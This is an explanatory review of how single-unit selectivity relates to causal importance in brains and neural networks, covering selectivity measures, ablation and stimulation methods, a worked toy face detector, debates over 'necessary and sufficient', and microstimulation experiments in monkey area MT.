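# Selectivity versus causal importance of single units in brains and neural networks

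## What selectivity and causal importance mean, and how each is measured

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often describe a single unit by what it responds to most. A unit is one neuron in a brain, or one neuron or feature map in an artificial network. A feature map is the grid of activity that one learned filter produces as it passes over an image. Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to some stimuli or classes than to others, and researchers measure it by observing the network. Causal importance is how much behaviour or output changes when researchers intervene on the unit's activity. Both fields have long used selectivity as a guide to causal importance.

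In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. They collected the photographs that most strongly activated unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer and marked the region of each photograph where the unit was active. The regions contained beds. The training labels named only places, such as bedroom or youth hostel, so the network had learned to detect beds without being given labels for them.

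The photographs show that beds raise the unit's activity, but not that the network relies on the unit to recognise bedrooms. Later layers may give that activity no weight, or a dozen other units may do the same work if this one is silenced. The same problem arises in brains. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of electrical stimulation in visual cortex, describes neurons that respond systematically to the offset between the two eyes' images even in "anti-correlated" depth patterns, where each bright dot in one image matches a dark dot in the other. The viewer sees no coherent depth in these patterns, apparently because later stages don't use the neurons' signal.

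### Tuning and the selectivity index

A neuron's tuning is the pattern of its responses across a range of stimuli, and its preferred stimulus is the one that produces the largest response. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe measuring tuning as the standard way to study single neurons. Its most famous success was David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery in 1959 that certain cells in visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular place. For artificial units, researchers either search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most strongly, as Zhou and colleagues did, or synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible, a technique called activation maximisation. Both methods sample only the unit's strongest responses, and most of its activity in ordinary use may be weaker.

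A selectivity index puts a number on the preference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted theirs from systems neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activity over all test images of each class, took the highest of these class averages (μ_max) and the mean across all the other classes (μ_rest), and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

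Suppose a unit's average activity is 8 for beds and 2 across the other classes. Its index is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that is active only for beds scores 1, and a unit with the same average activity for every class scores 0. The index is limited to this range only when activity cannot be negative, as with firing rates and the rectified units in these networks. For a feature map, Morcos and colleagues first averaged activity over all positions.

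A unit's selectivity score depends on the list of classes. A unit that responds to stripes could look unselective on a list of animals if zebras, tigers and several fish all activate it. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as stripes, and said their results might not carry over to feature selectivity.

They also pointed out that the index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit's activity is always exactly 1 for the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. Its index is only (10 − 5) / (10 + 5), or about 0.33, even though its activity always identifies the class. A second unit has activity 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine. Its index is 1, the maximum, but nine times in ten its activity only rules out a single class.

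Mutual information is the usual alternative. It measures how much, on average, knowledge of the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(activity; class) = H(class) − H(class | activity),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The graded unit in the example carries 3.32 bits, all there is to know about ten equally likely classes, and the "perfectly selective" unit carries 0.47. Real units are noisy and the contrast is less stark, but the two measures can still move in opposite directions. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity during training, the feature maps came out with lower class selectivity and higher mutual information than in networks without it.

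Another measure, network dissection, compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have labelled as a bed, a wheel or sky. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area. With this method, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier to 51 object classes, again without object labels in the training task. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that such a match leaves the unit's role unknown until someone removes the unit and checks whether the network gets worse at the concept. Mutual information has the same limitation, because it measures how much information an ideal observer could extract from a unit, and the rest of the network may extract much less.

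### The tools of intervention

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a paper on taking trained networks apart, gives a strict definition of what it means for a component of a network's weights to have no causal importance, and the definition carries over to units. A component is unimportant for a given input if removing it wholly or partly, alone or together with other unimportant components, leaves the output unchanged. Importance in this sense comes in degrees and is defined separately for each input. The bed unit could matter for a photograph of a bedroom and be irrelevant to one of a canyon.

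Artificial networks allow something close to this test. Ablation fixes a unit's activity at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the input. The experimenter can ablate exactly one unit, or any chosen set, for any length of time, and then fully reverse the change. The difficulty is choosing the constant. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's own average activity and found that the average did more damage. A plausible reason is that a selective unit's activity is near zero for most inputs, so later layers often receive values near zero from it but may rarely receive its average. Whatever the reason, the measured effect of removing a unit depends partly on the constant that replaces its activity.

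No method in routine use on brains is as clean. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2018 that technical limits made it hard to silence a single biological neuron and measure the result, though they expected newer optical methods to change that. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds very roughly 50,000 to 100,000 neurons, so with older tools even a small injection or a brief current affects many neurons at once.

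Microstimulation adds activity by passing a small current through an electrode in the tissue, usually in a short train of pulses. The monkey experiment in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* used 15 microamps at 200 pulses a second for 120 milliseconds. The direct effect ends at about the same time as the train, but how far it reaches is harder to determine. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* recounts an early estimate that one 40-microamp pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 0.4 millimetres away. A sphere of that radius contains roughly 13,000 to 27,000 neurons, though the pulse may excite only a fraction of them. Later experiments showed that the current also excites axons near the electrode tip, including those of distant cells, and that trains of pulses activate still more neurons through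 synapses.

In the computer model of *Stoney vs Histed*, the current triggered impulses in axons, which travelled backwards to the cell bodies. It never triggered a cell body directly. Raising the current activated more cells within the same volume. If real cortex works this way, lowering the current activates fewer cells but does not confine them to a smaller area. That matters for any claim that stimulation drove only neurons with one preference.

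The drug muscimol stops neurons near the injection from firing by activating receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, injected it into two visual areas of macaque monkeys and tested each animal before and after the injection on the same day. Firing at the recording sites fell to zero, but slow electrical signals persisted, so the drug had removed the output while input was still arriving. Experimenters can adjust the dose to the target. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* used about 3 microlitres, meant to silence one face patch (a cluster in which most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects) and little of its surroundings. The experimenters scanned the animals' brains from about one hour to two and a half hours after the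 injection, relying on the drug's effect to last for hours.

Optogenetic silencing is much faster. Chosen neurons are given genes that make them sensitive to light, so that a beam either inhibits excitatory cells directly or excites inhibitory cells, which then quieten their neighbours. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, measured the effects of eight such methods on the cortex of awake mice. With the better methods, a weak beam cut the firing of excitatory neurons within 0.4 millimetres by more than 80%. The silencing spread further than the light, to about a millimetre, because neurons just outside the beam lost the input that kept them active. A region that size contains tens or hundreds of thousands of cells. The silencing lasts as long as the light stays on, often a second or two. The tissue then tends to fire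 more than usual, which blurs the end of the silent period.

A lesion destroys tissue permanently. Li and colleagues group lesions with drugs and cooling as methods that affect more than a cubic millimetre of tissue, or at least some 50,000 neurons. Cicmil and Krug add that the effects of a lesion differ between individuals and change over time. An animal that performs normally a month after a lesion may never have needed the area, or may have learned to manage without it.

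Silencing one brain area can also change activity in others, by amounts that are hard to predict. Li and colleagues cite two cases in mice. Silencing a motor area on one side of the brain has little effect on the matching area on the other side, even though the two are heavily connected, while silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, makes cortical activity collapse immediately. So a change in behaviour need not come from the loss of the silenced neurons' own signals.

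### How experimenters score the effect

Animal experiments usually measure performance with a psychometric curve, a plot of choices against the strength of the stimulus. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its direction with an eye movement. The experimenters varied coherence, the percentage of dots that moved together. The share of correct answers rises with coherence from about 50%, which is guessing, towards 100%. A fitted curve gives the threshold, the coherence an animal needs to reach a set level of accuracy, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. If silencing an area makes the animal worse at the task, the curve moves to the right because the animal needs higher coherence to do equally well.

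Stimulation experiments generally plot how often the animal chooses one particular answer, such as "up", as the stimulus runs from strongly down to strongly up. If current at a site where neurons prefer upward motion produces more "up" answers, this curve shifts sideways. The size of the shift can be expressed as the change in the stimulus that would have the same effect, for instance adding ten percentage points of upward coherence. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* describes how researchers have read such shifts as evidence that selective neurons contribute to perception. But in its own experiment, in which monkeys judged how glossy an object looked, the sites with gloss-selective neurons did not quite coincide with the sites where current changed the monkeys' judgements.

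For image networks, the simplest score is accuracy on images the network has not seen before. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the drop in overall accuracy from the drop for each class. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so it can hide a large drop in one class. With 365 classes, a unit whose removal lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and had no effect on the others would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. The bed unit is a milder case, since removing it lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points and accuracy on youth hostels by 23.

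Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. It is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, so it can change even when the network's answer does not. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Loss is a common score for language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a short list of classes.

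Removing a single neuron can change the loss too little to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in a model with 250,880 neurons of the type tested, scored by the loss on the model's written-out reasoning. The median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of the effect of a sham disturbance no bigger than a rounding error. Importance scores for single neurons barely agreed between two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.06), and agreement became good only for groups of about 100 neurons (0.78). These results are a strong reason to distrust rankings of single neurons by average loss, but they don't show that no neuron matters, since a large effect on a few rare inputs would barely change the average.

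### Why selective units seemed to be the important ones

The British physiologist Horace Barlow gave the assumption its best-known form in 1972. His single-neuron doctrine held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of highly selective neurons, each representing a pattern about as complex as what a word describes, and that the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that the pattern is present. Recordings seemed to support this view. Charles Gross and colleagues found cells that responded to faces in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in human patients that each responded to pictures of one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers then found "cat neurons" in artificial networks, and later a unit that tracked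 the sentiment of product reviews.

Barrett and colleagues observe that neuroscience concentrated on clearly tuned neurons partly because of the limits of recording technology. Several studies since then have found that such neurons are fairly uncommon, and that neurons with no obvious preference carry plenty of information about the task, especially when researchers read many of them together.

By 2018, many selective units were well known, but very few tests had examined whether they mattered more than their neighbours. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, asked whether neurons that are easy to interpret are also more important to the network's computation. Because the networks were artificial, they and their co-authors could ablate units one at a time and compare the damage with the selectivity index. They found little relation between the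 two and warned that studying networks through their most selective units "may be misleading". They measured damage as the loss over all classes together. Zhou and colleagues objected the same year that this was the wrong way to measure the effect of a unit that serves only a few classes.

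## Why selectivity, necessity and sufficiency are separate claims

Morcos and colleagues and their critics disagreed about how to measure the damage from an ablation, but whichever measure is used, describing a unit's preference is different from describing its effects. A unit is selective for faces if it responds more to faces than to other things. It is necessary for recognising faces if recognition fails or gets worse when an experimenter removes it and leaves everything else as it was. It is sufficient, in a given context, if driving it there produces the answer "face" or makes that answer more likely. The definitions also apply to a group of units or a whole brain area, but what holds for the group need not hold for any of its members.

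A unit's inputs determine its selectivity. Whether it is necessary or sufficient also depends on its outgoing weights and on what the other units are doing at the time. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers who study the insides of trained networks too often assume that a property of a single neuron matters for the network's behaviour. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how that assumption can fail.

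### A face detector with four units

Suppose a detector has four units. It multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results and outputs "face" if the total is above 14.

| Unit | Activity for a face | Activity for any other image | Selectivity index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 0.11 | 1 |

A face gives a total of 5 + 5 + 0 + 10 = 20, and any other image gives 0 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 8, so the intact detector is always right. The means in the table are for a set of images in which half are faces.

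| Intervention | Total for a face | Total for another image | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | Both right |
| A set to 0 | 15 | 8 | Both right |
| A and B set to 0 | 10 | 8 | Faces missed |
| C set to 0 | 20 | 8 | Both right |
| D set to 0 | 10 | 0 | Faces missed |
| D set to its mean, 9 | 19 | 9 | Both right |
| A and B set to their means, 5 each | 15 | 13 | Both right, narrowly |
| A driven to 14 | 22 | 15 | Other images called faces |

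Unit C has the highest possible selectivity index, but later stages give it a weight of 0, so neither silencing nor driving it can change an answer. Recording from C would not reveal this weight, because C's responses are identical to those of A and B.

A and B back each other up. If A is removed, a face still gets a total of 15, which is enough for the correct answer. If both are removed, every face is missed, so the pair is necessary although neither unit is necessary alone. The redundancy is only partial, because removing A cuts a face's margin above the threshold from 6 to 1. A's importance is therefore zero when measured by the change in answers, but 5 when measured by the drop in the total.

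D is the least selective unit, but setting it to 0 causes every face to be missed. Most of D's activity is a baseline that adds at least 8 to the total for every image, and the threshold of 14 works only with that baseline. Only 2 points of D's activity distinguish faces from other images.

A unit's contribution to the gap between the two totals is

weight × (activity for faces − activity for other images),

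which comes to 5 for A, 5 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D. These add up to the full gap of 12. The selectivity index contains no weight, and it also cancels out scale: if a unit's activity were ten times larger for every image, its index would stay the same while its contribution grew tenfold. Scale seems to matter in real networks. Barrett and colleagues note that in research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting parts of them, one of the best signals of a feature map's importance is the summed absolute value of its weights. They suggest that the size of the map's activity may be what counts.

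Driving A to 14 on an image without a face adds 7 to the usual total of 8, and the detector answers "face". So A is sufficient without being necessary, but only when D is active. If D is silent, the same drive gives a total of 7 and the detector doesn't answer "face". A must also be driven above its natural maximum of 10, because at 10 the total is 13 and the answer stays correct.

### What should replace a missing unit?

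Setting D to 0 makes the detector miss every face, while setting it to 9 makes it miss none. Both changes remove the same information, because either way D no longer varies with the image and the gap between the totals falls from 12 to 10. In a detector that simply adds its inputs, the choice of constant moves both totals up or down together relative to the threshold, without affecting the gap. With D at 0, lowering the threshold to 5 would make the detector perfect again.

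Replacing A and B by their means shrinks the gap far more, to 2, but the detector still gets both answers right. The smaller gap causes more errors when the total is noisy. If the total varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 2, the intact detector is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The error rate rises to 0.6% when D is replaced by its mean, and to 31% when A and B are replaced by theirs.

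Noise also shows that the constant chosen to replace a unit's activity can reverse a ranking of single units. Setting A alone to 0 produces 15% errors and setting D alone to 0 produces 49%, so D, the unselective unit, looks more important. Setting each unit to its mean instead produces 4% errors for A and 0.6% for D, so A, the selective unit, looks more important. The network and the measure of behaviour are the same in both comparisons.

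*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two kinds of damage "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value causes by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of activity that never occurred in training. Zeroing D mostly causes spoofing, since D never falls below 8 in normal use.

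Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less, because a random replacement does the average damage of many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. They tested this on attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives something to someone, and the model should predict "John" as the next word. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their account, most of the damage from zero and mean ablation in this test was therefore spoofing.

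Another option is resampling, which gives the component the activity it had on some other, randomly chosen input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablation, calls this probably the most principled method, because every substituted value occurs naturally. Resampling can give very different results from mean ablation. If A and B both take their values from a random image, half the faces get a total of 10 and half the non-face images get 18, so half of all answers are wrong, whereas none are wrong with mean ablation. Li and Janson would attribute the difference to spoofing, which seems right in this example because A and B give the detector no information about the current image under either method.

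Mean ablation is also partly arbitrary, because the mean depends on the chosen dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it deletes only the information that varies across that dataset. If only one image in ten were a face, the mean of A and of B would be 1, a face would get a total of 11 after both replacements, and the detector would miss every face. The detector's answers stay the same under this ablation only if faces make up about 40% to 60% of the images.

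Replacing a unit's activity with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero, as it did in the image networks of Morcos and colleagues. The choice makes little difference when the mean is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for weights instead of activity, where replacing weights with their overall mean had nearly the same effect as setting them to zero.

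### Causes that single ablations miss

Philosophers call the situation of A and B overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so checking whether it would still have broken without one of them would suggest that neither was a cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who ablate one component at a time run the same test and will systematically miss redundant causes.

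A backup that acts only when the main cause fails is even harder to find. In language models, for example, some attention heads affect the output only after other heads are ablated, so ablating these backup heads in an intact model has little or no effect.

Mueller also discusses how causal effects can fail to carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but nobody would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, a selective unit can strongly affect a second unit, and the second unit can strongly affect the output, without the first having any effect on the output, so tracing each link separately isn't enough to show that the first unit affects the output.

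Testing every combination of components would solve the problem of redundancy, but a layer of 1,000 units already has 499,500 pairs. Mueller recommends searching over some combinations and also injecting high activity into inactive components, the opposite of ablation. In the toy detector, zeroing either A or C leaves the answer unchanged, so the answers alone don't distinguish them. Driving each to 14 does, because only A then changes the answer.

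It is unclear how often real networks contain true overdetermination. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, where effects usually add up and each cause has some measurable effect, as A does on the total. But researchers often discard effects below a cut-off, so they can still miss real causes. Mueller also warns that some kinds of feature may be encoded more redundantly than others, which could bias comparisons of selectivity with importance. If a network has many copies of its face detectors, each copy will look unimportant when ablated alone, even if the network relies heavily on them together.

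The strict definition of unimportance in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* accounts for this kind of redundancy because it covers combinations of components. A and B cannot both count as unimportant, since either can be removed alone but not both together. The definition also accounts for units that cancel out. If one unit adds 5 to the total and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the total. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which applies the same standard to language models, tests a sample.

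### "Necessary and sufficient" as logic and as laboratory shorthand

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" allow no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is a necessary condition of opening the door if the statement "if I opened the door, I used the key" is true. A sufficient condition guarantees its result. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay points out that no brain structure is sufficient for a mouse's cries in this sense, because the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Many circumstances are jointly sufficient for a complex behaviour, and neuroscientists almost never know all of them.

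Biologists still use the phrase "necessary and sufficient" in some 3,500 papers a year (Nature, 2018). Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, called this misapplied logic and proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" as replacements. One of their examples is the definition of a square. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so the two descriptions apply to exactly the same shapes. No experiment on a gene or a neuron establishes that kind of equivalence.

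In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin argues that when activating a circuit makes a cat chase a mouse, the experimenter has learned that activation was enough to produce the behaviour under those conditions, but not how the cat normally comes to chase mice. He suggests speaking of "relative-contingent" necessity and sufficiency, and maintains that intervening is not the same as explaining. Driving A to 14 illustrates this, because it produces the answer "face" in a way that no real face does.

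Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, defended the terms, replying that geneticists use them to summarise experiments, not to define anything. "Necessary" summarises an experiment that removes a gene's function, and "sufficient" summarises a different experiment that adds to it. Redundant genes can be sufficient without being necessary, and a gene that works only in combination with others can be necessary without being sufficient. They added that everyone in the field understands that a "sufficient" gene still needs the rest of the organism to carry out the process.

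This defence works if researchers state the context. J. L. Mackie called a cause that matters only in combination an INUS condition. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a paper about hospital infections, defines this as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A at 14 fits the definition because neither it nor D's 8 points can reach the threshold without the other, and a real face would have produced the same answer without either arrangement.

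Stating the context also removes some apparent contradictions about brain areas. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of a brain structure involved in memory. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. The paper concludes that an area can be dispensable under specific conditions and still matter under others.

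Anderson and Sternberg concede that the terms become ambiguous when an experiment manipulates a population, because different members may account for the two results. In the toy detector, silencing A and D together loses every face, and driving both to 13 makes the detector classify every other image as a face, so the group is necessary and sufficient. But silencing A alone loses no faces, and driving D alone to 13 changes no answer, so D accounts for the necessity and A for the sufficiency. Anderson and Sternberg recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and also sufficient "as a population". They mention a pair of fruit fly neurons that controls feeding, where one could argue that activating either neuron starts feeding but that only inhibiting both stops it.

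In research on language models, "sufficient" is ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but the test it describes leaves the rest of the model active. Researchers run the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, then patch in the component's activity from a run that had it. Patching A and B from a face into another image gives 10 + 8 = 18, and the answer is "face". With only A and B active, D's 8 is missing, so the total is 10 and the network fails to answer "face". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against describing a successful patch as the discovery of "the" mechanism, since other pathways may be equally sufficient and the output might have been the same without the patched one. *Position* (2026) adds that papers often assume,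 without saying so, that patching does not itself activate a dormant parallel circuit.

### Necessary for one thing or for everything

A part can also be necessary for a behaviour without having a specific role in it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara imagine that losing the neurons that control leg movements makes an animal less energetic, so that it stops fighting. A test would find these neurons necessary for aggression, even though they don't control aggression specifically. Anderson and Sternberg answer by distinguishing permissive from instructive roles. Petrol is permissive because a car won't run without it, but a full tank makes the car no faster than half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so only an experiment that increases activity can tell the two roles apart.

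A purely permissive unit in the face detector would be a gate. Suppose the detector works only while a fifth unit, equally active for all images, stays above some minimum. Silencing that unit would make the detector miss every face, but doubling its activity would change nothing. D is only partly permissive. Most of its contribution is the same for every image, but because the detector adds up its units' contributions, driving D above 14 also produces the answer "face".

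Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and other early computers, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others prevented all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 prevented one or two of the games from starting.

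The transistors implement simple functions such as adding, and some games need a particular function at start-up while others don't, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. Jonas and Kording also measured tuning, and found that a small number of transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. None of the five tuned transistors they present is directly related to that brightness, and they suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

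The chip is a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in brains, because its designers laid it out by hand, and brains have more redundancy and can reorganise after damage. But it proves that clean, complete data on single-part lesions can fail to reveal what the parts do. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

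A similar problem appears in language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution, an estimate of how much each component affects the output, to pick out the components that mattered for each of six tasks in five models. They then zeroed each task's set. Since removing anything from a model may hurt it, they compared the result with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

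necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the task's set) / accuracy of the intact model.

By this measure, sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were necessary for most tasks but not specific to them. With one attribution method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets for other tasks, and with another method the difference was 5.4 points. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from example to example. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons picked out for one example belonged to the set that recurred across the task. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. So a test of necessity for faces needs a second task on which removing the unit does less harm.

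### Parker and Newsome's criteria

Neuroscientists had a demanding standard for such claims long before these disputes. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, wrote that selectivity is essential for analysing sensory input but does not by itself establish a neuron's role in perception. They listed seven things that should ideally be true before anyone concludes that a neuron, or a set of neurons, plays a critical role in a perceptual judgement:

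1. Researchers have measured and analysed the neurons' responses and the subject's responses in comparable ways.
2. The neurons fire differently for the different stimuli while the subject performs the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the precision of the subject's judgements.
4. When the stimulus stays the same, chance variations in firing predict what the subject will decide.
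5. Interfering with the firing, for example by electrical stimulation, changes the subject's perceptual responses.
6. The firing does not depend on which movement the subject uses to report the decision.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons, temporarily or permanently, causes a measurable deficit, even if it is slight or brief.

The second and third points concern selectivity. Unit C meets both, and it could also meet the fourth if A, B and C shared a fluctuating input. Whenever that input was high, all three units would be more active and the detector would be more likely to output "face", so C's activity would predict the output without influencing it. Only interference and removal, the fifth and seventh points, would show that C has no effect.

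The words "some or all" and "slight" in the last criterion matter for units like A, which seem dispensable when the task is easy. Parker and Newsome thought that much of the best evidence came from judgements near the limit of what the subject can perceive. For example, suppose a faint face raises A and B in the toy detector only to 6 and D to 9. The total is 15, just enough for the detector to recognise the face. Without A the total is 12, and the detector misses it.

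## Electrical stimulation of motion-selective neurons in area MT

Parker and Newsome's fifth criterion was that interfering with neurons' firing should change the subject's perceptual responses. Newsome's laboratory had already run that test in area MT, a region of primate visual cortex where most neurons prefer one direction of motion. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe how a weak current in MT made monkeys report more motion in the direction the stimulated neurons preferred.

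### The random-dot task and the direction columns

In the random-dot task, a monkey keeps its gaze on a central point while a patch of flickering dots appears off to one side. Each dot lasts briefly before another replaces it. At 0% coherence every replacement appears at a random place, and at 100% coherence every replacement appears at the same small offset from its predecessor, so the whole patch drifts one way. After one or two seconds the dots vanish and two lights appear, one for each possible direction. The monkey answers by looking at one of the lights, and gets a drink if it is correct. Newsome and colleagues chose this display because it drives direction-selective neurons strongly and gives other neurons as little useful information as possible.

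They first checked whether MT neurons respond reliably enough to support the monkeys' judgements. For each of 60 neurons in two animals, they imagined an observer who compares the neuron's firing with that of an otherwise identical neuron preferring the opposite direction, and picks the preferred direction of whichever fires more. For one neuron, this observer would need 4.4% coherence to be right 82% of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. A single neuron therefore carries about as much information as the whole animal uses. This doesn't show that the animal uses that neuron, since unit C in the toy face detector also carried a perfect signal but had a weight of zero.

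Stimulation can test the causal importance of MT's signals because MT neurons with similar preferred directions lie together in columns perpendicular to the cortical surface. The preferred direction usually shifts gradually from one column to the next, so a weak current can excite mainly neurons with similar preferences. If neighbouring neurons had unrelated preferences, the current would add conflicting signals.

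### Current as added motion

Newsome and colleagues looked for sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path. They placed the dots in the neurons' receptive field, the part of the visual field where stimuli affect their firing, and moved them in either the preferred or the opposite direction at a speed to which the neurons responded strongly. On a random half of the trials, they stimulated the site with 10-microamp pulses, 200 a second, for as long as the dots were visible. The dots alone determined which answer earned the drink, so the monkeys gained nothing by basing their answers on the current.

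The current significantly changed the choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys: 18 of 38 in one animal, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of the 30, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. With a 5% significance criterion, chance would produce about three significant sites out of 62, and these would be as likely to shift choices away from the preferred direction as toward it. The effect was equivalent to adding 7.7% coherent dots at one site and 20.1% at another.

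These figures come from the sideways shift of the psychometric curve. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, give an equation for the conversion. If p is the probability that the monkey chooses the preferred direction, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂E.

C is the coherence in per cent, negative for motion in the opposite direction, and E is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. β₀ is the monkey's existing bias, β₁ is the effect of each percentage point of coherence, and β₂ is the effect of the current. Dividing β₂ by β₁ gives the equivalent coherence, the amount of visual motion that would change the choices as much as the current does.

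Suppose a monkey has no bias, β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 1. The equivalent coherence is 1 / 0.1 = 10%.

| Coherence of the dots | Preferred choices without current | Preferred choices with current |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | 5% | 12% |
| −10% | 27% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 73% |
| 10% | 73% | 88% |
| 30% | 95% | 98% |

With the current and no coherent motion, the monkey chooses the preferred direction on 73% of trials, the same share as with 10% coherence and no current. The current raises the share of preferred-direction choices by 3 to 23 percentage points, because it has little effect on choices that are already nearly certain. The equivalent coherence is 10% in every row, so it is a fairer measure for comparing sites and animals.

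The conversion assumes that the current moves the curve sideways without changing its slope, which is only roughly true. When Ditterich and colleagues also let the slope vary, the current made it about 16% shallower in one monkey and 28% shallower in the other. They suggest that the current adds a little noise along with the motion signal.

### How many neurons did the current reach?

Newsome and colleagues chose a current that, by an early estimate, directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. At ordinary cortical densities, a sphere of that radius holds roughly 130 to 260 neurons. The number actually affected is uncertain because axons and synapses can carry the effect further. The researchers had mapped preferred directions only along the electrode's path and didn't know those of neurons 50 micrometres to either side, so they thought it almost certain that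 the current sometimes reached other columns.

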